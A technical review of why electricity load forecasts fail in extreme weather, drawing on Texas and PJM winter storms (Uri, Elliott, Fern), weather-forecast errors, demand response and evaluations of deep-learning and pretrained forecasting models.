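Customers also cut their load without being disconnected. During Uri, large industrial users with contracts to reduce demand cut it by up to about 1,400 MW, and an emergency programme delivered roughly 1,100 MW on the first morning, according to King and colleagues. Some businesses had closed before the storm, ERCOT had asked the public to save power, and local lines failed. King and colleagues say nobody can divide the total reduction among its causes. If a factory has lost power, for instance, nobody can observe how it would have responded to high prices.

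These effects also occur in storms without load shedding. In January 2024, Texas set a winter demand record in a week when ERCOT asked for conservation on two mornings. *State Grid Weathered Cold Snap Despite Record Demand* (Fisher, 2024) reports that ERCOT's forecast was several thousand megawatts too high. Some of that gap may be power that people saved on request, and some may be due to ERCOT's tendency to forecast high. During Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, demand peaked 5 GW below the February 2025 record. The Texas Public Policy Foundation (2026) attributes the modest demand to the weekend, icy roads that kept people at home, and large industrial users that reduced their load.

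Whether to correct for such savings depends on what the forecast is for. An operator deciding whether to appeal for conservation needs to know what demand would be without an appeal. A model trained on mornings with appeals will underestimate that demand and could make the next appeal look unnecessary.

Storm damage lowers the recorded load as well, because a home with a broken line uses no grid power however cold it is. When power returns, the load may be unusually high for some hours while the heaters in cold houses all run at once. With rooftop solar, the same sunny afternoon now produces a lower grid load than it did before the panels were installed, but solar doesn't affect a winter peak before sunrise.

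### Why old extremes lose value

A longer history contains more storms, but the relation between weather and load changes over time. Shaffer and colleagues found that most of the load on the Texas grid has become more sensitive to cold.

Growth in demand is hard to correct for because its effect on extreme days can't be inferred from ordinary ones. Suppose load on a mild day has grown by 1.7% a year over ten years, from 40 GW to 47.3 GW, and load on a cold morning ten years ago was 60 GW. The same cold would now bring 71 GW if all uses of electricity grew in proportion, but 67.3 GW if the whole increase came from data centres that run at a constant level. If the increase came mostly from homes with electric heating, the figure could be well above 71 GW.

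*Assessing the Potential for Building Sector Retrofits to Mitigate ERCOT Electricity Shortfalls* (2024) simulates Texas with air-source heat pumps in its buildings. The heat pumps would have lowered peak demand every day of the year except during the week of Winter Storm Uri, when their efficiency fell and demand rose above that of the existing buildings. A model trained on the rest of that year would learn that heat pumps reduce peaks.

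An old storm can still be useful if the error left in its label after correction is small enough. In the earlier example, an estimate from one recent storm has a typical error of 3 GW. Averaging it with an old storm that is 10 GW too low because of outdated heating raises the error to 5.4 GW. If engineers can correct the old storm to within 2 GW, the error falls to 2.3 GW. Averaging reduces the error as long as the remaining bias is below about 4 GW. This suggests that a rough correction for growth might have made the cold days of January 2014 and January 2019 worth keeping in PJM's training data.

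The most severe Texas storms may have no load records to correct. The hourly load data that Lee and Dessler used begin in 1996 and lack 2001, while the weather records go back decades further, so cold spells before 1996 have temperatures but no matching load.

### Was the cold unprecedented?

Operators blamed some of their forecast errors on having no similar storm in their data. The longer weather record shows whether similar storms had happened before, and so how far that excuses the errors.

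Doss-Gollin and colleagues estimated how much heating today's Texans would have needed in past cold spells. For each hour and place, they calculated how far the temperature fell below 65 °F, then averaged across the grid's territory, weighting by 2020 population. December 1989 was substantially more severe than February 2021 over the worst six hours and about equal to it over two days. February 1951 was nearly as severe as 2021 over six hours, as was December 1983 over two days. The cold of 2011, which ERCOT used for its extreme scenario, was modest by comparison.

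Doss-Gollin and colleagues' estimates exclude data from 2021, so they could have been made before that year's storm. In most of the Texas grid's territory, cold that severe had a return period of less than 50 years, meaning a chance of more than 2% in any given year. The exception was a populous band from south-central to south-east Texas. They warn that the figures are sensitive to the method.

Lee and Dessler's results suggest that the event was rarer. The coldest day of 2021 averaged −11.1 °C across the state, the lowest since at least 1981. They estimate that such a day occurs once in 55 years based on the weather record, and once in 87 years based on a set of climate simulations. The year 1989 may rank differently in the two studies because Lee and Dessler averaged temperature over land area, while Doss-Gollin and colleagues weighted it by population.

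Uri also lasted unusually long. *How Widespread and How Extreme Was the Texas Freeze and Why*, an analysis by the risk-modelling firm AIR Worldwide, found that about 51% of Texas had its longest spell below freezing on record. At Austin's airport, the spell lasted 6.8 days, up from a previous record of 4.6. Because buildings keep cooling in a long freeze, even perfect load data from the 1989 freeze would have been an incomplete guide to demand on Uri's last days.

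A day with a return period of 55 years has about a 5% chance of appearing in a three-year training record, a 17% chance in a ten-year record and a 31% chance in a twenty-year record. Recent load data therefore probably contain no comparable event, and it would be unreasonable to expect a model trained only on those data to predict one well. Planners have less of an excuse, because they could have combined the temperatures of 1989 with a current temperature-demand curve. They would also have needed current population figures, since the state's population has nearly doubled since 1989, according to Texas Climate News (2022).

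Lee and Dessler object to relying on a longer record, because the climate has changed. They prefer simulations of the current climate and used 39 model runs covering 2016 to 2025. ERCOT told them that demand should exceed its extreme scenarios in 10% of years, but the rates in the simulations were 17% for summer and 19% for winter. Their objection probably matters more for heat than for cold. Old summers are likely to understate today's heat, while old winters may overstate how often severe cold will return. Doss-Gollin and colleagues expect climate change to affect peak heating demand much less than population growth will. One state forecast has the population growing 40% between 2020 and 2050.

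## How much of the error comes from weather forecasts and changed behaviour?

A load model with the right temperature-demand curve can still be wrong because it relies on a forecast of the next day's weather. At one US utility, temperature forecasts caused about as much error as the load model itself. Customers can also change their behaviour after the operator has issued the forecast. In the storm of January 2026, both problems contributed to large over-forecasts in PJM and Texas.

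### From a temperature error to a load error

For a small error in the temperature forecast,

load error ≈ temperature sensitivity × temperature error

In winter, a temperature forecast that is too warm makes the load forecast too low, and one that is too cold makes it too high. In summer, the reverse is true. Demand responds most sharply to temperature in extreme weather. By the Texas formula, a 1 °C error in the temperature forecast changes the load forecast by 1.5% at 10 °C but by 3.5% at −10 °C. Load forecasts would therefore get worse in deep cold even if weather forecasts were equally accurate all year.

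Because the curve steepens as temperatures fall, temperature errors that average zero still produce a slight under-forecast of load. Suppose the forecast is −10 °C and the actual temperature is equally likely to be 3 °C higher or lower. The colder outcome adds more load than the warmer one removes, so the average load is about 0.4 GW above the formula's value for −10 °C.

Temperature forecast errors in different zones partly cancel, unless one air mass covers all the zones. If ten equal zones have independent errors of 3 °F, the error in their average is typically just under 1 °F. If all ten are 3 °F warmer than predicted, the average is also off by 3 °F.

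### When a front arrives early

A weather forecast can have the right temperatures at the wrong hours. Suppose a front that lowers the temperature from 10 °C to −5 °C is forecast for 4 p.m. but arrives at 1 p.m. By the Texas formula, the drop raises load from 40.3 to 60.2 GW. The load forecast is therefore about 20 GW too low for three hours, even though the temperature error averages only 1.9 °C over the day.

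The real error would be smaller because buildings take time to cool and a front takes time to cross a state. On 22 December 2022, during Winter Storm Elliott, the front reached Dallas-Fort Worth around 8 a.m., Austin around noon, Houston around 4 p.m. and the Rio Grande Valley in the evening, according to ERCOT (2023). Behind it, temperatures commonly fell by 10 to 20 °F within minutes. The front reached the major cities several hours earlier than forecast, and the temperature drop was larger than forecast.

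ERCOT's load forecasts changed as the weather forecasts did. Its forecast for the 25 December peak rose from 47,961 MW on the 20th to 59,128 MW on the 23rd. The actual peak was 60,870 MW, so the first forecast was 21% too low and the later one 3% too low. Part of the revision may have come from ERCOT switching load models during the storm. Its forecasts for the 24th varied by about 2 GW over the same days.

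ERCOT blamed its errors in that storm mainly on software that had counted the holiday effect twice. But it said this fault made the forecasts too low for the 23rd and 24th, while the 8% under-forecast was for the evening of the 22nd, the day the front arrived. Weather errors may therefore have mattered more that evening than ERCOT's summary suggests. Finding out would require rerunning the models with the actual temperatures.

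### Tests with real weather forecasts

Li used data from a medium-sized utility on the US East Coast to test 100 versions of a regression on three supply areas, first with actual temperatures (ex-post) and then with forecast ones (ex-ante). The utility had bought six years of day-ahead temperature forecasts, issued at 7 a.m. for every hour of the next day.

The table gives the errors in 2015 and 2016 for the version that did best ex-ante in each area. The last column estimates the error that the temperature forecasts alone would cause. It is the square root of the difference between the squared ex-ante and ex-post errors, which assumes that the model's errors and the weather-related ones are independent and roughly bell-shaped.

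| Supply area | Ex-post MAPE | Ex-ante MAPE | Implied weather part |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA1 | 4.2% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| SA2 | 3.3% | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| SA3 | 4.0% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

The error from weather forecasts is about as large as the model's own error in SA1, somewhat larger in SA3 and about 40% larger in SA2. These figures average over all kinds of weather at a utility much smaller than PJM or ERCOT, so the split could be quite different in a storm. After Winter Storm Elliott, several operators' backcasts still had errors that better temperature forecasts would not have removed.

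#### Why simpler models did better

Li's regressions differed in how many earlier hours' temperatures they used. The best versions used the previous 6, 10 and 11 hours in the three areas when given actual temperatures, but only 1, 3 and 1 when given forecasts. Earlier temperatures help because buildings hold heat. But when a model predicts demand for an hour late tomorrow, the temperatures for the ten hours before it are also forecasts, and each adds its own error.

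Li then used data from 2017 and 2018 to test whether choosing a model by its ex-ante error improves forecasts. Doing so lowered the MAPE from 5.84% to 5.48% in SA2 and from 5.77% to 5.66% in SA1, but raised it slightly in SA3. The average relative improvement was a modest 2.4%, but the only extra requirement is archived weather forecasts.

Researchers who lack such archives often add random noise to the actual temperatures. But Li found that real forecasts can stay too warm or too cold for long stretches. This matters for any model that averages temperatures over time. Independent hourly errors of 3 °F mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.6 °F in a 24-hour average, whereas a forecast that is 3 °F too cold all day makes the average 3 °F too cold as well. Tests with random noise can therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

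The temperature errors were also larger when the forecast showed a rapid change over the next few hours, as it does before a front. Li used this pattern to predict the size of the error in each temperature forecast and to choose a load model accordingly. This improved accuracy over using a single model by 7.4% in the hours with the least reliable forecasts, but by only 0.8% across all hours with forecast temperatures below 55 °F or above 70 °F.

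#### Disagreement between weather providers

Newer studies also use real weather forecasts. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026) predicts French national load a day ahead with temperature and cloud forecasts from three providers. Their forecasts of the same weather differ significantly, and a model that receives only one provider's forecasts has no information about that disagreement.

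Leaving out weather forecasts would avoid these errors but reduce accuracy overall. *Weather-Informed Probabilistic Forecasting and Scenario Generation in Power Systems* (2024) compared models with and without weather forecasts on load, wind and solar data from MISO. The models with weather forecasts were consistently more accurate. For wind power, both were about equally accurate for the first five hours, when the current state of the system is still a good predictor, and the models with weather forecasts were more accurate after that.

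### PJM in January 2026

Winter Storm Fern brought heavy snow, sleet and ice to much of PJM's territory from 23 to 26 January 2026, followed by days of severe cold. On 22 January, PJM forecast a peak of 147,347 MW for 8 a.m. on Tuesday the 27th, which would have been a record. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) reports that the period's highest load was an instantaneous peak of 140,049 MW on the 29th, so the forecast for the 27th was more than 7 GW too high.

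PJM needed a forecast that far ahead because of the gas market. It had to commit gas plants by 9 a.m. on Friday the 23rd for the whole period up to 10 a.m. on Tuesday. The record was predicted for just before the end of that period, four days after the deadline. Severe winter storms are hard to predict so early, as FERC (2025) had noted in its outlook for that winter.

#### How much temperature explains

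PJM defends the 147 GW forecast as logical. It started from the January 2025 record, which it rounds to 144 GW, and added about 2 GW for demand growth. It added about 2 GW more because the forecast effective temperature, which accounts for wind, was 2 °F lower than on the record day. The sum is 148 GW, close to the forecast.

The effective temperature on the 27th was 6 °F warmer than PJM had expected on the 22nd. If a 2 °F difference changes demand by about 2 GW, a 6 °F difference changes it by about 6 GW. This figure is an inference from PJM's rounded numbers. If the 2 GW was rounded from anything between 1.5 and 2.5 GW, the result ranges from 4.5 to 7.5 GW. Temperature could therefore account for nearly all of a 7 GW error or for less than two-thirds of it, and the actual error may have been larger than 7 GW.

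Another comparison suggests that temperature was not the only cause. The lowest effective temperature, averaged over PJM's territory, was 0 °F in both this cold wave and that of January 2025. With 2 GW of growth since then, equal cold might have produced a peak load of around 146 GW, but the actual peak was 140 GW. This check is rough because the coldest hour may not be the hour of highest load, but the gap of about 6 GW could reflect a considerable change in behaviour.

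PJM found that the weather forecasts were much too cold all week, even a day ahead. On the 27th, the forecast for the 30th was 5 °F too cold. Li's results point to the risk of errors like this, which keep the same sign for a week. Such errors are worse for an operator than ones that change direction from day to day, because they lead to the same wrong decision every time.

#### Closures after the deadline

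PJM also attributes the error to schools and government offices staying closed for several days. The day-ahead load forecast must be published by 1 p.m., but schools usually announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., so the day-ahead model usually can't account for them. Dispatchers can still lower the forecast at 5 a.m., before the morning peak between 7 and 9 a.m., but by then PJM has already committed many of the plants.

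Announcing closures earlier would solve only part of the problem. PJM doesn't get closure data in one place or in a common format, and it has difficulty converting the effect of closures into megawatts. Closure decisions depend on local conditions and on the judgement of whoever makes them. Remote work has also made closures more common, so past snow days may be a poor guide to demand on future ones.

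In principle, a model could learn to expect closures from a forecast of heavy snow, but it would need enough past snow days to learn from, and the southern part of PJM's territory has few. During a long closure, an operator could also assume that schools shut today will be shut tomorrow, which would help on the third day but not on the first.

### Texas in the same storm

ERCOT also over-forecast demand. It had warned of a potential peak of about 84,500 MW, but actual demand was lower on both 26 and 27 January. Its first account, *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), published on 28 January, attributed the difference mainly to cloud cover, which kept parts of north and coastal Texas slightly warmer than expected, and to widespread school and business closures, which lowered demand, especially during the day.

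Two weeks later, ERCOT (2026) published estimates of how much large customers had cut their use:

| Customers | Estimated reduction (MW) |
|---|---|
| Oil and gas operations | 4,200 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 4,100 |
| Steel manufacturing | 420 |
| Data centres | 170 |
| Hydrogen and electrofuel plants | 75 |

Together these come to almost 9,000 MW. Adding them back gives a Monday morning peak of 84,558 MW, which implies an actual peak of about 75,600 MW. The original figure was about 12% higher, but calling the difference a forecast error isn't quite fair, because ERCOT had assumed that customers would make no reductions.

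The adjusted peak is within 0.1% of the original figure, which would support the load model if the adjustment covered everything that lowered demand. But ERCOT had first named clouds and business closures as the main reasons for the difference. If they lowered demand too, either the 9,000 MW is too high or the model would have under-forecast without all these reductions. The two explanations may also overlap, since a steel mill that shut for the storm could count as both a business closure and a large customer's reduction. ERCOT had no estimate for the closures and said it was still analysing the difference.

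The response of large customers is a concept shift that has grown quickly. During Elliott, large flexible customers such as Bitcoin miners and other data centres cut their use from 1,530 to 130 MW at the peak, most of them once the power price passed roughly $70 to $110 per MWh. Three years later, cryptocurrency miners alone cut their use by 4,100 MW. By the Texas formula, 2 °C of extra cold at around −5 °C would add the same amount of load. Training data from earlier winters would have included only a fraction of this response.

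A high forecast may even contribute to its own error, because large customers who expect a record peak also expect high prices and can plan to shut down. ERCOT told such customers about grid conditions before and during Fern, so the load it then measured was partly a reaction to its own warnings.

### What the over-forecast cost

One cost of running too many plants is uplift, which market operators pay to plants whose market revenue doesn't cover the cost of running as instructed. PJM's independent market monitor puts these payments at $805 million for the ten days from 24 January to 2 February (Romero Luna, 2026, *Winter Storm Fern*). Average load was 125,573 MW, so uplift came to roughly $27 per MWh, on top of an average real-time price of $290.

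PJM scheduled plants early mainly because it was unsure of supply, so the $805 million does not measure the cost of a bad load forecast. Some units could not start or run reliably in such cold, and nobody knew whether enough gas would be available. Gas cost more than oil for most of the period and more than $100 per million British thermal units at some trading points, which made every early commitment expensive. The payments were also concentrated, with 31% going to 51 units in the ComEd zone, around Chicago, and another 34% to ten units elsewhere. The forecast of a record peak probably added to the bill, but the monitor does not report how much.

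Demand was also high, though not relative to the forecast. No other ten-day period in PJM's history had an average load within 5% of this one. Power Magazine reports that grid operators across the country declared 26 energy emergency alerts during Fern, and that NERC's chief executive called the storm "a near-miss event".

Early scheduling had benefits too. Plant outages due to fuel problems peaked at about 1,600 MW in Fern, compared with 9,500 MW in Elliott, and Romero Luna credits PJM's caution for the drop. But some of the drop must be due to the gas industry, because by PJM's figures, gas production in the Northeast fell by only about 5% in Fern, compared with 30% in Elliott.

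The bill is still in dispute. The utility Monongahela Power wants to recover $145 million and argues that PJM may have broken its own rules by scheduling gas plants in advance, according to *PJM urges FERC to dismiss Mon Power ‘fishing expedition’* (Howland, 2026). PJM has asked FERC to dismiss the complaint.

FERC and NERC reviewed the winter in FERC's *System Performance Review of the Winter 2026 Arctic Cold Period*. When FERC announced the findings in September 2026, it praised the grid's strong performance and credited advance commitments as one reason. It also said there was still a need for better load forecasting, more gas infrastructure, and better coordination between the gas and electricity industries.

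### Can machine-learned weather models help?

Machine-learned weather models predict the motion of the atmosphere from patterns in decades of past weather data, whereas conventional models calculate it from physical equations. The latest evidence suggests that, at least for heat, the machine-learned models don't have the same trouble with rare events as learned load forecasters, although some studies found that they do, as one might expect.

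In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested two learned models, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, against the main physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on forecasts of air temperature over land worldwide in 2022. Each model produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible weather. They also included a statistically corrected version of the ECMWF ensemble, which is closer to what weather services issue. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded every value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour.

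The learned weather models predicted heat records better than the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble at every lead time from 12 hours to five days. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext2. On these records, the ensemble average was typically off by 1.4 to 2.9 °C for the learned models and 2.8 to 4.1 °C for the ECMWF ensemble.

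The corrected ECMWF ensemble missed about as few records as the learned models, but it predicted too many. Records occurred only 0.72 times as often as it forecast, compared with 0.97 times for WeatherNext2. False alarms also matter to grid operators. PJM's problem during Fern, for example, was that the forecast cold did not fully arrive.

#### Why earlier results differed

Zhang and colleagues had found earlier in 2026 that learned models underestimate record heat and predict it less accurately than physical models do. Wessel and colleagues attribute this to the type of forecast. Zhang's team mainly tested models that give a single value and were trained to minimise squared error. The value that minimises this error is the average of all possible outcomes, which is nearly always milder than the extremes. Zhang's team compared these averages with a single run of the physical model, which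 can reach an extreme value, though not necessarily in the right place or at the right time.

The difference matters because many load models accept only one temperature for each hour. If the front is equally likely to arrive at 1 or 4 p.m., the average forecast for the three hours in between is 2.5 °C, although the real temperature will be either 10 °C or −5 °C. The Texas formula gives a load of 47.6 GW at 2.5 °C, but the average of the two possible loads is 50.3 GW. A load model that receives the average temperature will be 2.7 GW too low on average, and much further off on any particular day.

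#### Cold spells and local forecasts

The evidence on cold is thinner. Wessel and colleagues tested only heat, in a single year. Schaible, Karlbauer and Butz (2025), in *Deep Learning Weather Prediction Models Exhibit Outstanding Accuracy*, compared learned models with ECMWF's physical model in hot and cold spells over North America and Europe. They report that the learned models did better, most clearly in North American cold spells, but their conference abstract gives no figures.

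Utilities can also adapt a general weather model to their own territory. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) describes a model that its developers fine-tuned for Hydro-Québec, where a 1 °C error in the temperature forecast can shift the load forecast by hundreds of megawatts. They report better temperature forecasts at the utility's weather stations, including during the unusually hot summer of 2024.

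Better weather forecasts would reduce load errors by less than they reduce temperature errors, because the load model's own error would remain. For temperature three days ahead, WeatherNext2 scored 25% better than the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble and about 13% better than the corrected one. If the weather part of Li's error in SA1 fell by 25%, the ex-ante MAPE would fall from 6.0% to 5.3%. A 13% reduction, which is more realistic for a utility that already buys corrected forecasts, would lower it to 5.6%.

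## What do tests of deep forecasters show in extreme weather?

Deep networks' errors in extreme weather are mostly two to three times their ordinary errors in the two recent studies that report these figures for grid load. One study covers Texas and the other covers five grids in the United States and Europe. Neither tests the networks on an operator's task, which is to predict tomorrow's load from a weather forecast, and neither compares them with a good simple model in extreme weather.

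### One hour ahead in Texas

Abubakkar and colleagues forecast Texas electricity demand an hour ahead with a weighted average of two networks. A Transformer gets 62% of the weight, and the rest goes to a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the sequence to pick out short patterns. Both use observed weather. The team trained the networks on data from 2018 to 2022, tuned them on 2023 and tested them on 2024 and 2025. The test years include an Arctic outbreak in January 2024, a summer heat dome and a cold snap in December 2024.

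They flagged 142 hours with unusual load to measure performance in extremes. The table gives the MAPE of their networks and of two models from an earlier study by some of the same researchers.

| Model | All hours | Extreme hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, earlier study | 2.20% | 4.30% | 2.0 |
| Transformer, earlier study | 1.41% | 1.30% | 0.9 |
| Convolutional network | 1.72% | 3.48% | 2.0 |
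| Transformer | 1.28% | 2.61% | 2.0 |
| Average of the two networks | 1.18% | 2.07% | 1.8 |

The earlier Transformer's error was slightly lower in extreme events (1.30%) than overall, but Abubakkar and colleagues warn that this figure uses a different definition of extreme events and isn't comparable with their own results. The LSTM's 4.30% probably has the same problem, because they write in their introduction that this LSTM reached 95.7% accuracy, or 4.3% error, on the extreme events of 2024 in the earlier study. If so, the LSTM's error doubled on events where the earlier Transformer's didn't rise, but neither figure was measured on the 142 flagged hours.

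Chance may explain some of the smaller differences. Abubakkar and colleagues trained each network three times from different random starting points, and the MAPE varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.12 percentage points. Over all hours, the combined forecast's MAPE is only 0.10 points lower than its Transformer's. In the flagged hours it is 0.54 points lower, but there are 142 of those hours, about six days' worth, from an unknown number of separate events.

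### A baseline that is easy to beat

The study also includes a linear regression with a MAPE of 11.10%, more than nine times that of the combined networks. This gap is weak evidence for deep learning, because a forecast that repeats the last hour's load would also beat the regression.

Abubakkar and colleagues report that 99.5% of the hour-to-hour changes in their training data were smaller than about 4,800 MW. Suppose all of those changes were as large as 4,800 MW, and the other 0.5% covered the whole distance between the lowest and highest loads in the data, 56,075 MW. The average error from repeating the last hour would then be

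0.995 × 4,800 + 0.005 × 56,075 ≈ 5,060 MW

The LSTM's average error was 1,402 MW, compared with 7,390 MW for the regression. The average error from repeating the last hour's load must be far below the 5,060 MW limit, because most hourly changes are much smaller than that. On a day when load climbs from 45 to 65 GW and falls back again, it moves 40 GW in 24 hours, so repeating the last hour would be off by about 1,700 MW on average, not much worse than the LSTM.

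A regression that had the last hour's load as an input should do at least as well as repeating it. This one therefore either lacked that input or had some other fault. Its root-mean-square error, 7,538 MW, is only 2% above its average error, which means that it missed by a similar amount in nearly every hour. The size of the miss varied with a standard deviation of

√(7,538² − 7,390²) ≈ 1,490 MW

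If the regression's misses were all in the same direction, adding one constant to every forecast would have cut its root-mean-square error to about 1,490 MW, the same as the LSTM's. The published figures don't show whether they were. They do show that the comparison provides almost no evidence of how a competent regression would perform. The study also gives no result for the regression in the flagged hours.

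Predicting demand one hour ahead is also much easier than an operator's task. A model predicting demand for seven on a freezing morning already has the six o'clock reading, which includes most of the extra heating. PJM has to predict the next day's peak, yet its error of 1.17% in November 2025 was almost the same as the networks' 1.18%. Using observed weather is fair in an hour-ahead test because operators have those observations, but a test without weather forecasts can't show what happens when a forecast is wrong.

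### Which hours count as extreme?

Abubakkar and colleagues flagged hours with a Hampel filter, which compares each load with the median of the surrounding month. It marks an hour if

|load − median| > 3 × median absolute deviation

where the median absolute deviation is the typical distance of that month's loads from their median. This rule uses no weather data. It can flag a very low load on a mild holiday, and it can overlook a heat dome that lasts for weeks, because the dome raises the median itself. Dividing the combined networks' average error in megawatts by their percentage error gives a rough typical load of 63 GW for the flagged hours and 60 GW for all hours. The highest load in the data is 85 GW, so most of the flagged hours were probably not times of very high demand.

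Choosing hours by their load also makes any model look worse. Suppose load has a predictable part with a standard deviation of 4 GW and an unpredictable part with a standard deviation of 2 GW. When load is 10 GW above normal, the unpredictable part accounts on average for

10 × 2² / (4² + 2²) = 2 GW

Even a perfect forecast of the predictable part would then be 2 GW too low on average in those hours, even though it is unbiased overall. Choosing hours by temperature avoids this bias as long as the unpredictable part is unrelated to temperature.

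Debnath and Mia do define extremes by weather, as three or more days in the hottest or coldest 5% for the calendar month. Because the thresholds change with the month, they include summer heat in October, which can be hard to forecast. But they also count three unusually mild days in January as a heat wave, even though such days reduce demand. A test of load forecasts in dangerous heat would need a fixed threshold as well.

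Some studies of "extreme weather" test forecasters on storms rather than heat or cold. *Comparative Analysis of Hybrid Deep Learning Models for Electricity Load Forecasting* (Unlu and Peña, 2025) tested networks on simulated hurricanes. The researchers spread New England's load over a standard 118-node model grid, generated artificial wind speeds, and multiplied the load by a factor between 0 and 1 to imitate power cuts and repairs. The best network had a MAPE of 11.68% during the hurricane. Hurricanes lower load because customers lose power, whereas extreme temperatures raise it. The reduction that the networks had to predict was also simulated, not measured in a real storm.

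### What the networks respond to

Abubakkar and colleagues used SHAP to estimate how much each input contributed to each prediction, and the ranking of inputs changes in the flagged hours. In normal hours, recent load contributes most, followed by the hour of day and air temperature. In the flagged hours, temperature ranks first and recent load second, while the hour of day drops to fifth. Wind speed rises from seventh to fourth, and precipitation from eighth to sixth. The study's abstract contradicts these detailed results by describing temperature as dominant in normal operation.

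A model that responds to weather in the same way at all times could produce what Abubakkar and colleagues call a regime shift. SHAP measures how far an input moves the prediction away from the model's average output. Suppose a model adds 100 MW for every metre per second of wind above an average of 4. Wind of 6 metres per second contributes 200 MW, and wind of 12 contributes 800 MW. The contribution quadruples even though the model's rule is unchanged. Stronger wind alone could also explain the threefold rise that they report for wind. To show that the networks had changed their response, the study would have to compare the effect of one more metre per second in normal and extreme hours.

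Air temperature, wind and "feels-like" temperature are also separate inputs, although "feels-like" temperature is calculated partly from the other two. The way SHAP divides credit among them can be fairly arbitrary. The ranking barely changed when the researchers repeated the calculation with 20 different reference samples, so it is reproducible, but that doesn't settle how to interpret it.

Operators can still use attributions to catch mistakes, though a sensible attribution doesn't show that the forecast is accurate. If a network predicts a steep rise in load before a cold front and most of the rise is attributed to the weekday, someone should check the forecast.

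### Five grids, a day ahead

Debnath and Mia's test is closer to an operator's task. They trained networks on 2015 to 2020 data from PJM, ERCOT, Germany, France and Great Britain, tuned and calibrated them on 2021, and tested day-ahead forecasts on 2022 and 2023. The table gives average errors in megawatts. Their own model, the Bayesian Transformer, uses randomness inside the network to estimate its uncertainty.

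| Model | PJM, all hours | Five grids, heat waves | Five grids, cold snaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1,842 | 3,241 | 3,089 |
| Transformer | 1,621 | 2,987 | 2,874 |
| Average of five Transformers | 1,589 | 2,318 | 2,201 |
| Bayesian Transformer | 1,573 | 2,104 | 1,987 |

If errors are proportional to grid size, the LSTM's error in heat waves is roughly three times its ordinary error. The columns show a rise of only about three-quarters because the ordinary error is for PJM alone, while the heat-wave error is an average across five grids. PJM is by far the largest of the five, with a peak of about 165 GW compared with an average of about 98 GW, so the LSTM's ordinary error of 1,842 MW there would correspond to an average of about 1,100 MW across all five. The same calculation gives a ratio of about three for the single Transformer and a little over two for the Bayesian one. The networks'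 accuracy relative to grid size was similar on all five grids, which supports this estimate.

Every model had a slightly larger error in heat waves than in cold snaps, although PJM's long record of high summer loads might suggest the opposite. The errors are averages over five grids with very different heating and cooling, and the heat waves include warm spells in winter, so the results don't show whether heat or cold is harder to forecast on any one grid.

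Averaging five Transformers reduced the error by only 2% over all hours at PJM, but by more than 20% in both heat waves and cold snaps across the five grids. One would expect this if networks that agree on ordinary days extrapolate differently, because averaging can partly cancel their errors where they disagree, though it can't remove an error that all five share.

The networks receive no weather data for the day they are predicting, so their task is harder than an operator's on the day before a cold front. Their errors in extremes therefore reflect both a wrong response to the cold and the lack of weather data showing it was coming. The study can't separate these causes, and it doesn't report whether the networks predicted too little or too much demand.

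A model can also be accurate on average but unstable in extreme weather. An LSTM can have a lower average error than gradient boosting and support vector machines (an older method that fits a smooth function to the most informative training examples), yet its percentage error can still swing widely from day to day in hot and cold waves. An operator might prefer a slightly less accurate model with steadier errors, because they make reserves easier to plan.

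### Pretrained models

Pretrained models are trained on thousands of series, some with sudden jumps, so they might be better at forecasting a load that is not in their data for a particular grid. Recent tests rank these models by average or median error, which is a poor measure of how well they forecast such loads.

In *Time Series Foundation Models for Energy Load Forecasting on Consumer Hardware*, Simeone (2026) tested four such models on Texas load from 2020 to 2024, without further training or weather data. The best, Moirai-2, had a day-ahead error about 0.31 times the typical error of repeating the load from a week earlier. Simeone lists Winter Storm Uri, which struck in February 2021, among the test's distribution shifts, but all 2,352 planned forecasts fall in spring 2020, winter 2022–23 or summer 2023. Winter Storm Elliott falls within the winter period, but the day-ahead forecasts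 cover only seven of that winter's roughly 90 days, so they may miss it.

Moirai-2 did much better with more past load. It needed about 12 weeks to reach 0.31, and scored 0.89 with two days. Short histories may explain part of the poor result in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026), where five pretrained models had average errors of 7.8 to 12.3% of peak load in Texas. They received at most two days of history for a day-ahead forecast, so their input didn't include the same weekday a week earlier. That study compares the models in eight ways, none of which concerns extreme weather.

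In *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026) show how much information about the next day helps a forecast. They tested day-ahead forecasts over a full year for New England, California and an unnamed North American utility. The most accurate model was Chronos-2 after further training on each grid's data.

| Grid | MAPE without next-day inputs | MAPE with exact next-day inputs |
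|---|---|---|
| New England | 3.23% | 1.67% |
| Unnamed utility | 2.69% | 1.99% |
| California | 2.55% | 2.13% |

Forecasts for New England improved most, but their inputs also included the grid operator's day-ahead demand forecast. The utility's only outside weather input was temperature, so its error reduction of about a quarter is a better indication of how much weather data helps.

Debnath and Mia's results look surprisingly good next to these figures. Their Bayesian Transformer had an error of about 1.5% of PJM's typical winter demand without weather data for the next day, while the best pretrained model had errors of 2.55% to 3.23% under the same restriction. PJM's size may make its load smoother and easier to predict, but the difference is large enough to warrant an independent check.

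Kaljevic and colleagues also added random noise to the next-day inputs. When the noise was as large as the typical error of a simple statistical forecast of those inputs, TimesNet, a convolutional network trained only on the grid's own data, beat Chronos-2 on all three grids. The ranking of models can therefore depend on the accuracy of the weather forecast, which tends to be lowest just before a front. Kaljevic and colleagues acknowledge that real forecast errors can persist for hours, whereas their noise was independent from one hour to the next. They do not report separate results for extreme days.

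*EnergyBench* (2026) avoids artificial noise by testing forecasts live in European power markets. It freezes every model's inputs before the day-ahead market closes, so the forecasts can't use later information. It ran ten pretrained models both with and without weather and other outside inputs, and all ten did better with them, averaged over prices, wind, solar and load. For load, though, models that used only past values were about as accurate as those with outside inputs. The results cover 2 October to 2 November 2026. Demand responds little to temperature in mild autumn weather, so they are weak evidence of how the models would rank in a January cold spell.

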